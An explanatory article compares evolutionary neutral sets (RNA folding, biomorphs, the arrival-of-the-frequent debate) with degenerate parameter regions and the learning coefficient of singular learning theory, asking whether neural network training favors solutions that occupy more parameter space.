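# Degenerate parameter regions and neutral sets: does training favor what occupies more of the search space?

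## What are neutral sets and degenerate parameter regions?

In evolutionary biology, a neutral set is the set of all genotypes that produce the same phenotype. In machine learning, a degenerate parameter region is a part of a neural network's parameter space where the parameters can vary with little or no change in how well the network fits its data. Both exist because many gene sequences can give the same form, and many parameter settings can give the same network behavior. Evolution tends to find a phenotype sooner when its neutral set is larger, and among equally good solutions, Bayesian statistics puts more probability on the more degenerate ones. Whether neural network training behaves like evolution or Bayesian inference is partly an empirical question, because it is a different process from both.

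### Sequences that fold into the same shape

A genotype is a sequence or list of genes, and a phenotype is the trait or form it produces. Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues (2019), in *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*, trace the distinction to Johannsen, who saw that the two do not correspond one-to-one. The genotype-phenotype map is the rule that assigns a phenotype to each genotype. In whole organisms, the genotype alone does not determine the phenotype, which can also vary with the environment or by chance. In a genetically identical population of bacteria, for instance, a few cells go dormant and so tolerate an antibiotic that kills the rest. Theorists therefore do much of their work on molecules, where a computer can calculate the phenotype from the sequence.

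RNA is the standard example. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide (A, C, G and U) that folds back on itself where nucleotides pair up, G with C, A with U, or G with U. The sequence is the genotype, and the pattern of pairs, called the secondary structure, is the phenotype. Aguirre, Buldú and colleagues (2011), in *Topological Structure of the Space of Phenotypes*, computed the fold of all 4¹² = 16,777,216 sequences of 12 nucleotides, taking the structure with the lowest predicted energy each time. They found 57 structures, plus the open chain in which nothing pairs. Some of their counts are below, with matching brackets for paired nucleotides and dots for unpaired ones.

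| Structure | Sequences | Share of all sequences | Separate neutral networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(((....)))..` | 218,567 | 1.3% | 16 |
| `((........))` | 2,208 | 0.013% | 1 |
| `(.(....))...` | 800 | 0.005% | 3 |
| `(.(.....).).` | 54 | 0.0003% | 1 |
| `............` (open chain) | 14,325,304 | 85% | not analyzed |

The sequences in each row form a neutral set. Their share of all sequences is the phenotype frequency, *f*, which is the chance that a sequence chosen at random has that fold. The most common folded structure is about 4,000 times as frequent as the rarest, and the imbalance is just as clear in longer molecules. *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts* reports that, at length 20, about 1.1 × 10¹² sequences share 11,218 structures, and 95% of the sequences belong to a tenth of the structures. *Maximum mutational robustness in genotype–phenotype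 maps follows a self-similar blancmange-like curve* estimates that the number of structures grows roughly as 1.8 to the power of the length. The number of sequences grows as 4 to the power of the length, so the average neutral set more than doubles with each added nucleotide.

In population genetics, a mutation is neutral if its effect on fitness is too small for selection to act on. The study of these maps uses a narrower definition, under which a neutral mutation must leave the phenotype unchanged. Greenbury, Schaper and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic Correlations Greatly Increase Mutational Robustness*, prefer the narrower definition because it does not depend on the environment, the population size or the mutation rate.

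The last column of the table matters because a population explores sequences mostly by single mutations, and these may not connect all the members of a neutral set. A neutral network is a part of a neutral set whose members can reach one another through single mutations that never change the phenotype. Only two of the 57 structures have a neutral set that forms a single network. The 800 sequences that fold into `(.(....))...` form networks of 404, 341 and 55. Neutral sets split this way because turning a G–C pair into a C–G pair takes two mutations, and the first breaks the pair. Greenbury and colleagues estimate that a stem of *n* pairs splits its neutral set into around 2ⁿ networks. Phenotype frequency can therefore overstate how many sequences a population can reach without changing phenotype.

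Mutational robustness is the share of single mutations that leave the phenotype unchanged. A 12-nucleotide sequence has 36 single mutants, three at each position. In the data of Aguirre and colleagues, a sequence that folds has on average 16.74 single mutants with the same fold, a little under half. If the folding sequences were scattered at random, each would have on average only 5.26 folding neighbors, even counting those with a different fold, so sequences with the same fold cluster together. Robustness describes a sequence's immediate surroundings, whereas frequency, *f*, is a count over the whole space. *A tractable genotype–phenotype map modelling the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure* confirms that in RNA, robustness rises only with the logarithm of frequency, so a thousandfold difference in *f* goes with a modest difference in robustness.

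### Parameters that compute the same function

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a chosen measure of how badly the network's outputs match the training data. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starts from random parameters and takes many small steps to reduce the loss, each computed from a small batch of the data. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the parameters to the function the network computes with it. The parameters fully determine this function, unlike genes, whose effects also depend on environment and chance.

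A very small network is enough to show that this map, too, is many-to-one. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, studied networks with a single layer of hidden units, the intermediate elements between input and output. With two hidden units and one input *x*, such a network computes

f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + a₂ tanh(b₂x + c₂)

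where tanh is an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. Each unit has an incoming weight *b*, a bias *c* and an outgoing weight *a*, and *d* is added at the end, which makes seven parameters in all. Now set a₂ to zero. The second unit contributes nothing, so b₂ and c₂ can take any values whatever: a whole plane of parameter settings computes one and the same function, and on any data set the loss is constant across that plane. In *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters* (2023) the term for such a setting is "losslessly compressible", since a network with fewer hidden units could do the same job. The example carries over to bigger networks. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, points out that if one column of a weight matrix is zero, the corresponding row of the matrix before it can change freely.

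The small network has other redundancies. If the two units have the same incoming weight and the same bias, only the sum a₁ + a₂ matters, so one can grow while the other shrinks. If b₂ is zero, the second unit adds a constant, which *d* can absorb. Farrugia-Roberts proves that if a function needs fewer hidden units than the network has, straight-line moves through these redundancies connect all the settings that compute it. If the function needs at most half of the hidden units, as in this example, seven straight segments are enough to connect any two of these settings.

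A function that needs both hidden units is produced by only eight parameter settings, which are related by swapping the units and flipping all three signs of either unit. These settings are isolated points, so any small step away from one of them changes the function.

Almost all parameter settings are of this isolated type, and a random draw has zero probability of landing exactly on a₂ = 0. Degenerate settings still matter because settings near them fit almost as well. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, a network with a₂ = 0.001 differs from the one-unit function by at most 0.001 at every input, whatever b₂ and c₂ are. The plane therefore lies inside a slab of parameters that fit almost equally well, while an isolated solution has only a small region of such parameters around it.

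The example also shows why size is harder to measure for parameters than for RNA sequences, which can be counted. Parameters are continuous, and even the plane of settings for the one-unit function has zero volume in a seven-dimensional space. Researchers have dealt with this in two ways.

One is to make the description of functions coarser. Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, identify a function with the labels it gives to a finite list of inputs, so that small changes in the parameters usually leave it the same. They call the set of all parameters that yield a function its "neutral space", and say outright that the name comes from genotype-phenotype maps. The functional volume of a function, P(f), is then the probability that parameters drawn at random from the prior compute it. The prior is a probability distribution over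 parameters before any data come in; here it is normally the distribution from which training draws its starting point. (The *f* in P(f) stands for a function, not for a phenotype frequency.)

In one of Zhang and colleagues' test cases, the inputs are the 128 possible strings of seven binary digits. There are 2¹²⁸ ways to label them, far too many to go through. Zhang and colleagues could estimate P(f) from 10⁸ random parameter settings only because a small number of functions take up so much of the volume. The largest volumes belong to the trivial functions that give every input the same label. Similarly, the RNA structure with by far the largest neutral set is the open chain, which is useless for most purposes. In both fields, size alone can decide the outcome only after selection has removed the molecules that do not work or data has ruled out the functions that do not fit.

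In learning, Bayes' rule uses the data to turn the prior into a posterior, the probability distribution over parameters after reweighting each setting by how well it fits. In the simplest case, a function is ruled out unless it reproduces every training label, and the functions that remain keep their relative volumes. If two functions both fit the data and the first has a thousand times the functional volume of the second, the first is a thousand times as probable under the posterior. Repeatedly drawing parameters at random and keeping only those that fit is equivalent.

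The other way of measuring size keeps the functions exact and examines the parameters around one solution. It comes from singular learning theory, the branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different parameters can give the same function. Its central quantity, the local learning coefficient (LLC, written λ), measures how fast the volume of nearly-as-good parameters around a solution shrinks as the tolerated increase in loss shrinks. A lower λ means a more degenerate solution. Geometry like the slab around a₂ = 0 lowers λ.

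### The two claims

The evolutionary claim is that populations discover phenotypes with larger neutral sets sooner and more often. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, derived this for a standard model of a population under mutation and selection and tested it in simulations, including simulations of RNA. They also concluded that a frequent phenotype can spread through the whole population even when mutation could produce a much fitter one, because the fitter one is rare and has not yet appeared. They named this effect the arrival of the frequent. Data from natural RNAs are consistent with these results. Martin, Camargo and Louis (2024), in *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, cite a comparison of functional RNAs of length 126 that describes their structures coarsely. The 68 structures found in a database of such molecules are all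 among the 96 most frequent of about 10¹² possible structures.

The Bayesian claim is that, among solutions that fit the data equally well, the posterior puts more weight on the more degenerate ones. *Patterning* (2026) states that the learning coefficient (λ) "determines which algorithm the posterior favors among equal-loss alternatives". The result concerns large amounts of data. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) states that the region with the smaller λ *eventually* has the greater posterior mass, so the order may differ while data are scarce.

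These claims differ more than their wording suggests, and neither is about SGD. The evolutionary claim describes a process over time, in which a large neutral set can outweigh a disadvantage in fitness. The Bayesian claim describes a probability distribution, and in the form just given, a region's size matters only when comparing regions that fit the data equally well.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) linked SGD to the arrival of the frequent, suggesting that training, like evolution, first reaches what random sampling would produce most often. However, they compared the outcomes of training with functional volume and did not use the learning coefficient, λ. If training follows functional volume, that would not by itself show that it prefers solutions with a low λ.

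This matters in practice because training data leave most of a network's behavior undetermined. In one setup from Mingard and colleagues, a network learns to tell even digits from odd ones on 10,000 images, then labels 100 new ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, ways to label the new images, all compatible with a perfect training score. Which labeling the network produces must therefore depend on something else: the architecture, the starting point, the optimizer's path, or the amount of parameter space that each function occupies.

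Levine gives an example in which training could produce either of two goals. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game, and the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. "Go to the coin" and "move right" fit that training equally well, and no further test with the coin in its usual place could have distinguished them. When the researchers moved the coin, they found that the agent had learned to move right. If we know the learning coefficients of two such solutions, we can use singular learning theory to predict which one the posterior would favor. Levine considers it a central open question whether gradient descent selects solutions in the same way.

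## Why does evolution find phenotypes with large neutral sets first?

Selection can favor a phenotype only after a mutation has produced it. A phenotype with a large neutral set is a larger target for mutation, so on average it appears earlier. Schaper and Louis used this reasoning to derive a formula for the waiting time until a phenotype first appears.

### How long a new phenotype takes to appear

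Schaper and Louis used the Wright–Fisher model, a standard model in population genetics. It has a fixed number *N* of asexual individuals, each with a genotype of *L* letters. Every generation produces *N* offspring, which replace it. Each offspring's parent is picked separately at random, with probability proportional to fitness. The offspring inherits its parent's genotype, except that each letter has a probability μ, the mutation rate, of changing to a random other letter.

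Suppose all individuals have the same phenotype. How soon a particular new phenotype first appears depends on φ, the probability that a random single mutation turns the current phenotype into the new one, averaged over the current phenotype's neutral set. The population produces about *NL*μ mutations per generation. (Schaper and Louis assume *L*μ is small, so hardly any offspring have two mutations.) A fraction φ of these mutations produce the new phenotype, so the expected number of arrivals per generation is *NL*μφ.

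If arrivals are independent of one another, the chance that none has happened after *t* generations is exp(−*NL*μφ*t*). The median discovery time *T* is the time at which this chance has fallen to one half:

T = ln 2 / (N L μ φ)

The new phenotype's fitness is absent from the formula. Selection cannot hurry the first appearance of a phenotype, however useful it would be.

The new phenotype's frequency, *f*, approximates φ. If phenotypes were scattered over the genotypes at random, a mutant would be like a random draw from the whole space, and φ would equal *f* whatever the current phenotype was. Real maps are not random, since sequences with the same fold cluster together. But Greenbury and colleagues found that for mutations from one phenotype to another, φ still follows *f* quite well when averaged over a large neutral set. They checked this in RNA of length 20, a model of protein folding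 and a model of how proteins assemble into clusters. The agreement was weakest for protein folding.

To the extent that φ is proportional to *f*, the waiting time is proportional to 1/*f*. For example, two RNA structures of length 20 with frequencies of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸ have neutral sets of about 110 million and 11,000 sequences. A population of 100,000 with a mutation rate of 10⁻⁵ per letter produces 20 mutations per generation. If φ equals *f*, the median wait is about 350 generations for the frequent structure and 3.5 million for the rare one, and the chance that the rare one appears first is 1 in 10,001. Doubling the population halves both waits, so their ratio stays the same.

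### When mutants are rare

This calculation treats the population's mutants as a fair sample of everything within one mutation of the neutral set. That is reasonable when *NL*μ is much greater than 1, because the population is then polymorphic, meaning it contains many different genotypes. When *NL*μ is much less than 1, the population is monomorphic. Nearly all individuals then have the same genotype, so mutation can reach only that genotype's neighbors.

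A monomorphic population moves through its neutral network by genetic drift, the random change due to luck in who reproduces. Neutral mutants arise *NL*μρ times per generation, where ρ is the mutational robustness, and each has a 1/*N* chance of eventually spreading to the whole population. The *N* cancels, so the population moves to a new genotype about once every 1/(*L*μρ) generations. Until then, it keeps producing mutants of its present genotype. With a four-letter alphabet, that genotype has 3*L* neighbors, and each arises about once every 3/(*N*μ) generations. The population therefore produces each neighbor about *N*/(3*L*ρ) times before it moves on.

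If this number is large, most mutants are repeats. The population has already tried everything nearby and has to wait for drift to bring it somewhere new, so extra individuals do not speed up the search. In the formula for *T*, the quantity 3*L*ρ then takes the place of *N*:

T = ln 2 / (3 L² μ ρ φ)

If *N* is much smaller than *L*, the population moves on before it has tried most of the neighbors, and the original formula applies again.

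The table below repeats the worked example for a monomorphic population, with a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸ and a robustness of one half.

| Population of 100,000, *L* = 20 | Median wait, *f* = 10⁻⁴ | Median wait, *f* = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| Polymorphic (μ = 10⁻⁵) | 350 generations | 3.5 million generations |
| Monomorphic (μ = 10⁻⁸) | 1.2 billion generations | 12 trillion generations |

The lower mutation rate accounts for a factor of 1,000 in the slowdown, and repeated mutants account for the remaining factor of about 3,300. In both rows, *T* differs by a factor of 10,000 between the two phenotypes, because it is proportional to 1/φ in both regimes.

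The 1/*f* rule applies only to phenotypes rare enough that the population has to wait for them. In a polymorphic population, any phenotype with φ above 1/(*NL*μ) is likely to be present from the start or to appear within a generation or two, so differences in frequency above that level hardly affect which phenotypes are available to selection.

### Simulations of RNA

Schaper and Louis first simulated an artificial map with phenotypes scattered at random. The two formulas matched the results at high and low mutation rates. At intermediate rates, they had to multiply *N* by a fitted number.

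Schaper and Louis then turned to RNA of length 20. The population started in a neutral network of about 460 million sequences that share the third most frequent structure. Single mutations from this network lead to 8,639 of the 11,219 phenotypes, counting the open chain. A population of 100 evolved for two billion generations at a mutation rate of 10⁻⁵, and any individual that left the starting phenotype had no offspring. The most frequent phenotypes appeared after about 1,000 generations. By the end, 3,705 of the reachable phenotypes had not appeared, and Schaper and Louis estimate that finding them all would take more than 10¹³ generations. Waiting times therefore span ten orders of magnitude. The value of φ predicted the order of discovery well, although waiting times could differ about tenfold between phenotypes with very similar φ.

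These runs concern only discovery. To test whether early arrival can outweigh fitness, Schaper and Louis had two phenotypes compete, both fitter than the starting one. The population had 1,000 members, each a sequence of 12 nucleotides, and the starting network had 1,932 members. A mutation from that network produced the frequent phenotype with probability 0.067 and the rare one with probability 0.0015, a ratio of about 45. No single mutation could turn either competitor into the other. The frequent phenotype was 0.2% fitter than the starting one, and the rare phenotype's advantage ranged from 0.2% to many times that. Each run ended when one of the two fixed, or spread through the whole population.

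The frequent phenotype was much more likely to fix, even when the rare one was much fitter. Higher mutation rates made the rare phenotype more likely to appear at least once, but the frequent one still appeared earlier and far more often. At the highest rates, the rare phenotype also lost more of its offspring to harmful mutations because it was less robust, an effect known as survival of the flattest.

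A ratio of 45 is small compared with the differences in RNA of length 20, where a rare phenotype may never appear. But a 0.2% advantage is weak selection for a population of this size, so the result may not hold when selection is stronger.

### Biomorphs and natural RNA

Martin and colleagues ran a similar contest with stronger selection and a very different map from genotype to phenotype. They used biomorphs, line drawings that grow by repeated branching, which Richard Dawkins devised to show how selection can build complex forms in small steps. The genotype is a list of nine whole numbers. Eight set the lines, the ninth sets the number of rounds of branching, and a mutation raises or lowers one number by one. Martin and colleagues drew all 46,118,408 genotypes within a fixed range and counted two drawings as the same phenotype if they matched on a 30-by-30 pixel grid. They found about 9.8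 million phenotypes. Some have around 100,000 genotypes, while about nine million have only two.

Much of this inequality comes from unused genes. A drawing with few rounds of branching never uses some of its genes, and each unused gene can take any of seven values without changing the drawing, which makes the neutral set seven times larger. Drawings with large neutral sets therefore tend to be simple.

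In the first simulation, every biomorph was equally fit. A population of 2,000 evolved for 100,000 generations at a very high mutation rate of 0.1 per gene, and phenotypes appeared roughly in proportion to *f*. Of the three phenotypes that Martin and colleagues tracked, the most frequent had about seven copies in an average generation, the middle one appeared about once every 28 generations, and the rarest appeared twice in the whole run.

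For the contest they used 500 individuals and a mutation rate of 0.0001, and again chose two improvements that a single mutation could not turn into each other. The frequent one had a φ of 0.0097 and the rarer, fitter one a φ of 0.00019, about 50 times less. The smallest fitness advantage they tried was 2%, ten times that of the frequent phenotype in the RNA contest. They repeated each combination of advantages 1,000 times. Across the whole range, the fitter phenotype was unlikely to appear even once before the first fixation. When it did appear, it usually fixed. Selection acted as expected on the phenotypes that appeared, ensuring that an improvement took over, but differences in arrival largely determined which one.

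However, Martin and colleagues estimate that most of the biomorphs Dawkins chose to illustrate have the smallest neutral sets. If only phenotypes of that kind matter, there is no difference in neutral set size to affect which ones evolution finds first.

For natural RNA, the main evidence is still the comparison at length 126, where every structure in the database of natural molecules was among the most frequent. Martin and colleagues stress that selection matters too. A random sequence would be unlikely to do any particular job in a cell, so selection must have picked out the sequences that work. Almost all of those sequences seem to have structures that are among the most frequent, as we would expect if rare structures hardly ever arise.

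The comparison covers only the end result, though, and other processes could produce the same pattern. Frequent structures might happen to suit the functions that cells need. Populations that evolve long enough to move back and forth between phenotypes should also spend more time in those with large neutral sets, as free-fitness theory describes. The simulations show that early arrival is enough to produce such a bias, but not how much of the natural pattern it explains.

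### Where frequency is a poor guide

The rule that φ is proportional to *f* fails for some pairs of phenotypes. In the RNA simulations above, 2,580 phenotypes had a φ of zero from the starting network, and some of them had large neutral sets. Biomorphs are a more extreme case. From one starting phenotype that Martin and colleagues examined, single mutations reach only 261 others, so φ is zero for 99.997% of all phenotypes. Among the phenotypes within reach, φ tends to rise with *f* but levels off for the most frequent. In the biomorph contest, the frequent phenotype had a φ about 650 times its *f*. It was about 16 times as frequent as the rarer one, but its φ was about 50 times as large. Global frequency therefore ranked the two correctly but substantially underestimated the difference in φ.

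Even when the average φ is close to *f*, the mutations that lead to a phenotype are not spread evenly over the neutral set. Greenbury and colleagues compared RNA of length 20 with a random map and found that if a sequence has one neighbor with a given new phenotype, it tends to have several, so fewer sequences have any. For one pair of common structures, 12% of the sequences with the first had at least one neighbor with the second, compared with the 20% expected from an even spread. Neutral neighbors also tend to have similar mutants, so a small step along the neutral network makes fewer new phenotypes accessible than a jump to a random member of the set. Both patterns slow discovery, especially in monomorphic populations.

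Clustering also makes the search possible. A population can drift over long distances only if a typical genotype has at least one neutral neighbor, which requires a robustness above 1/(3*L*). For RNA of length 55, Greenbury and colleagues put this threshold at about 0.006 and the average phenotype frequency at about 10⁻¹³. In a random map, where robustness equals frequency, nearly every genotype would have no neutral neighbors. The estimated average robustness of real structures at this length is 0.14, more than 20 times the threshold.

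### Arrivals in bursts

The derivation of *T* treated arrivals as independent, but in monomorphic populations they come in bursts. Martin, Schaper and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Poissonian Bursts in the Arrival of Phenotypic Variation*, call a genotype a "portal" if the new phenotype is among its neighbors. A population can produce the new phenotype by a single mutation only after it drifts onto a portal. It then produces the phenotype repeatedly until it drifts away. The expected number of copies per burst is at least the number of repeats worked out above, *N*/(3*L*ρ).

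One simulation tracked how often a particular phenotype arose in each stretch of 3,000 generations, as 1,000 RNA sequences of length 12 evolved for ten million generations. If arrivals were independent, most counts would lie within one standard deviation of the average, but only 0.18% did. The count was below this range in 73% of the stretches and above it in the other 27%. Arrivals were somewhat bursty even in a random map, because each genotype has a limited number of neighbors, and the clustering of portals in the real map made them burstier.

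Bursts weaken the influence of fitness. A single mutant with a small advantage *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of taking over the population, because most new mutants die out by bad luck. If mutants arrive one at a time, doubling *s* halves the wait for a successful one. If they arrive in a burst of *M* copies, one of them will probably succeed as long as *s* is well above 1/*M*, and a larger advantage makes little difference. In simulations where *s* rose about a hundredfold, the average time to fixation fell by a factor of 62 with independent arrivals, but by only 2.6 on the RNA map.

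The same applies when two phenotypes compete. With independent arrivals, the odds that the rare phenotype fixes first are roughly

(s_rare × φ_rare) / (s_frequent × φ_frequent)

so a sufficiently large fitness advantage can make up for rarity. In the RNA contest of Schaper and Louis, the rare phenotype would need about 45 times the advantage of the frequent one to have an even chance. With large bursts, the outcome depends mainly on which kind of portal the population reaches first. Martin and colleagues tested this on RNA with a φ of 0.0074 for the frequent phenotype and 0.00023 for the rare one. Raising the fitness of the rare phenotype helped it much less than the formula predicts.

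Bursts therefore strengthen the arrival of the frequent, at least relative to fitness. They also give a phenotype with many portals an advantage over one with the same φ concentrated in a few, which changes the measure of size that matters. The effect is weaker in polymorphic populations and in those with fewer individuals than letters in the genome. Martin and colleagues doubt, for example, that it matters much for fast-mutating influenza viruses.

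### The dispute over arrival bias

Biologists dispute whether differences in arrival shape adaptation outside such models. In a 2022 commentary, the evolutionary biologist Erik Svensson argued that "mutation bias is unlikely to overpower selection" except under restrictive conditions. Mutation bias here means that some mutations happen more often than others. These conditions include small populations, high mutation rates, weak selection, little standing variation (few useful variants already present in the population), and reciprocal sign epistasis, in which each of two mutations is helpful or harmful depending on whether the other is present.

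Cano, Couce and colleagues, in *Misrepresenting biases in arrival*, reply that most of these conditions are unnecessary. They trace the objection to an argument by the geneticists J. B. S. Haldane and R. A. Fisher, who treated mutation as a pressure that raises or lowers a variant's share of the population. Mutation rates are so low that even weak selection in the opposite direction easily overcomes this pressure. Cano and colleagues accept this for variants that are already present. But selection can't act on a new variant until mutation has produced the first copy. An improvement that arises more often than another can therefore take over the population more often, even if it is less beneficial, and this requires neither a high mutation rate nor a small population.

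The formula for *T* supports them on population size, because *N* affects the waiting times for both phenotypes equally. Cano and colleagues also point to models in which arrival bias works without epistasis, but both contests described above used competitors that could not mutate directly into each other, and the biomorph simulations counted only the first fixation. If an easy path led from the frequent phenotype to the fitter one, the frequent phenotype might still win first but later be replaced.

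Cano and colleagues also cite a 2015 experiment in which Couce and co-workers exposed three strains of the bacterium *E. coli* to rising doses of an antibiotic. The strains tended to produce different kinds of mutation, and the mutations that made them resistant differed accordingly. This is strong evidence that mutation bias caused the difference, because the experimenters varied the bias itself. In another set of experiments they cite, on three species of virus that infect bacteria, the most common adaptive change was never the most beneficial one. Similarly, of two mutations that make leukemia resistant to the drug imatinib, the one more common in patients gives less resistance but arises more often.

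The two sides are closest on standing variation. Cano and colleagues concede that the classical view is "safe" when evolution only reshuffles existing variants, and in Schaper and Louis's model, frequency differences stop mattering for phenotypes that are present from the start. Svensson considers standing variation abundant in nature. How much arrival bias matters therefore depends largely on how often adaptation requires new mutations, which is likely to vary between bacteria, viruses and animals.

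The experiments also don't test the effect of neutral set size directly. They concern chemical differences that make some mutations a few times more likely than others, whereas neutral sets can differ in size by many orders of magnitude. The mechanism is the same, because selection can act only on variants that mutation has already produced. But the evidence for the effect of neutral set size is still mostly from simulations, along with the pattern in natural RNA.

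## Why does a lower learning coefficient mean more posterior weight?

Evolution favors large neutral sets because mutation tends to produce their phenotypes sooner, but timing plays no role in the Bayesian posterior. A region's posterior weight is the combined weight of all the parameter settings in it. If the best settings in two regions fit equally well, the region with more settings that fit nearly as well has more weight. With enough data, that is the region with the lower learning coefficient, λ.

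### How volume shrinks with the tolerated loss

Let w* be a solution whose loss is the lowest in its neighborhood. Let K be the amount by which the loss exceeds that minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings with K below ε. Three small examples show how V(ε) can depend on ε.

The first is K = w², with a single parameter *w* between −1 and 1. K is below ε when *w* is within √ε of zero, so V(ε) = 2√ε. The second, K = w⁴, has a flatter bottom. K stays below ε when *w* is within ε^(1/4) of zero, so V(ε) = 2ε^(1/4). Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the volume by a factor of 100 in the first case but only 10 in the second.

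The third example is K = a²b², with both parameters between −1 and 1. Whenever one of them is zero the other has no effect, as with a₂ and b₂ in the small tanh network. K is therefore zero along two lines that cross at the origin. The settings with K below ε form a cross-shaped region around these lines, with area

V(ε) = 2√ε (log(1/ε) + 2)

where log is the natural logarithm. As ε shrinks, the logarithm outgrows the 2.

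These volumes all follow one pattern. As Watanabe (2022) explains in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, if the loss is a smooth enough function of the parameters, then for small ε

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, the whole number *m* is the multiplicity, and *c* is a constant. The table also includes an ordinary two-parameter bowl, a² + b², for comparison.

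| Loss above its minimum, K | λ | m | Share of settings with K < 10⁻⁴ | Share with K < 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| a²b² | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| a² + b² | 1 | 1 | 0.008% | 0.0000008% |

Classical statistics assumes a bowl that curves upward in every direction, like the one in the last row. With *d* parameters, such a bowl has λ = d/2. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) interprets λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the good parameters when the tolerated error, already small, halves. The bowl in the last row needs one extra bit per halving, and w⁴ needs a quarter of a bit.

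For more complicated losses, mathematicians look for new variables u₁, u₂, … in which K is a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) × u₂^(2k₂) × …. The change of variables also rescales volume by a factor that behaves like u₁^(h₁) × u₂^(h₂) × …. Then λ is the smallest of the numbers (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ), and *m* is the number of variables that tie for the smallest. For w⁴, *k* is 2 and *h* is 0, so λ is 1/4. For a²b², both variables give 1/2, so λ is 1/2 and *m* is 2. The bowl a² + b² is not already a product of even powers, but setting a = u and b = uv turns it into u²(1 + v²), with a volume factor of |u|. The factor 1 + v² never comes near zero, so it does not affect the exponent, and λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. A theorem by Heisuke Hironaka guarantees that suitable variables exist for any analytic loss, but finding them for a realistic network is usually infeasible.

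A smooth, invertible change of coordinates can change *c* but does not change λ or *m*. Since λ measures how fast a volume shrinks, not how large it is, its relation to neutral set size needs separate treatment.

### From volume to posterior weight

In this theory, the loss is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the observed outputs. The usual classification loss has this form, as does squared error if the noise is Gaussian. The probability of all *n* training outputs is exp(−nL_n(w)), where L_n(w) is the average loss on those *n* examples. Multiplying this probability by the prior and integrating over a region gives the region's unnormalized posterior mass.

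Suppose for now that the training loss equals the true average loss, the average over all the data the network could have received. At the solution itself, every region with the same minimum loss has the same factor exp(−nL). What remains is the integral of exp(−nK), which for the first two examples is

∫ exp(−n w²) dw ≈ 1.77 / n^(1/2)

∫ exp(−n w⁴) dw ≈ 1.81 / n^(1/4)

At n = 10,000, these are 0.0177 and 0.181, so the second region has about ten times the mass of the first, although the best setting in each fits equally well. The ratio grows with n, from about 3 at n = 100 to about 100 at n = 100 million.

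The powers of *n* come directly from V(ε). The factor exp(−nK) is close to 1 where K is far below 1/n and close to 0 where K is far above it. The integral is therefore roughly the volume of settings with K below 1/n. More precisely, it is the average of V(t/n) over values of *t* weighted by exp(−t), which for large *n* works out as

c Γ(λ + 1) n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1)

where Γ(λ + 1), the gamma function, is just a constant, equal to 0.886 when λ is 1/2 and 0.906 when λ is 1/4. Taking minus the logarithm and restoring the factor for the loss at w* gives Watanabe's formula for the free energy of the region:

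F = n L_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

If regions A and B have the same loss and the same multiplicity, the posterior odds of A over B are roughly *n* to the power λ_B − λ_A. At *n* = 10,000, a difference of 1/4 gives odds of 10 to 1, as above, and a difference of 5 gives odds of 10²⁰ to 1. When λ is equal, the region with the higher multiplicity has the advantage, which grows slowly with *n*. Under a uniform prior, a²b² has 5.6 times the mass of w² at *n* = 10,000 and 10 times at *n* = 100 million.

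The bounded term contains the prior density and the constant *c*, and it can determine which region has more posterior mass when data are scarce. For example, a loss of 10⁸ × w⁴ has a lower λ than a loss of w² but much steeper walls, so its region has less posterior mass until *n* reaches about 90 million. The claim about equal-loss regions therefore holds only once *n* is large enough.

The regions' losses must also be very nearly equal for λ to matter. With *n* = 10,000 and a difference of 5 in λ, the more degenerate region gets more posterior weight only if its loss per example exceeds the other region's by less than about 0.0046. With a million examples, that margin falls to 0.00007, because the loss term grows like *n* and the λ term only like log *n*.

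The formula also connects λ to prediction. The expected loss of the posterior's averaged prediction on the next example equals the expected increase in total free energy when that example is added. Since λ log *n* grows by about λ/*n* per example, a lower λ for the model as a whole means a smaller expected loss above the best possible loss.

### What the theorem assumes

The derivation above replaced the training loss with the true average. The total loss over *n* training examples fluctuates around its expected value, and these fluctuations could in principle exceed log *n*. Watanabe's theorem shows that, under certain conditions, the fluctuation near a solution, relative to its value at the solution, is only about the square root of nK. The settings that matter have nK around 1, so the fluctuation there is also around 1 and changes only the bounded term.

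The conditions include that the examples are independent draws from a single distribution, that the parameter space is bounded, and that the prior is smooth and positive around the solution. Watanabe notes that Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice in statistics, is zero at singular points and makes λ at least d/2, which removes the advantage of degeneracy.

The model's log-probabilities must also be analytic, meaning that near any parameter setting they exactly equal a power series in the parameters. Networks built from tanh units satisfy this condition, but the ReLU unit, which outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, does not satisfy it as stated because it has a corner at zero.

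The simplest version of the theorem assumes realizability, meaning that some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution of the data exactly. A weaker condition, relatively finite variance, is enough. It requires all the best settings in the region to make the same predictions, and nearby settings to differ from them in a controlled way. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, say it is unclear how reasonable this condition is for real data. They add that the theorem's technical assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and that many can be relaxed case by case. For the local version of the formula, they also assume that w* is at least as degenerate as any equally good setting nearby.

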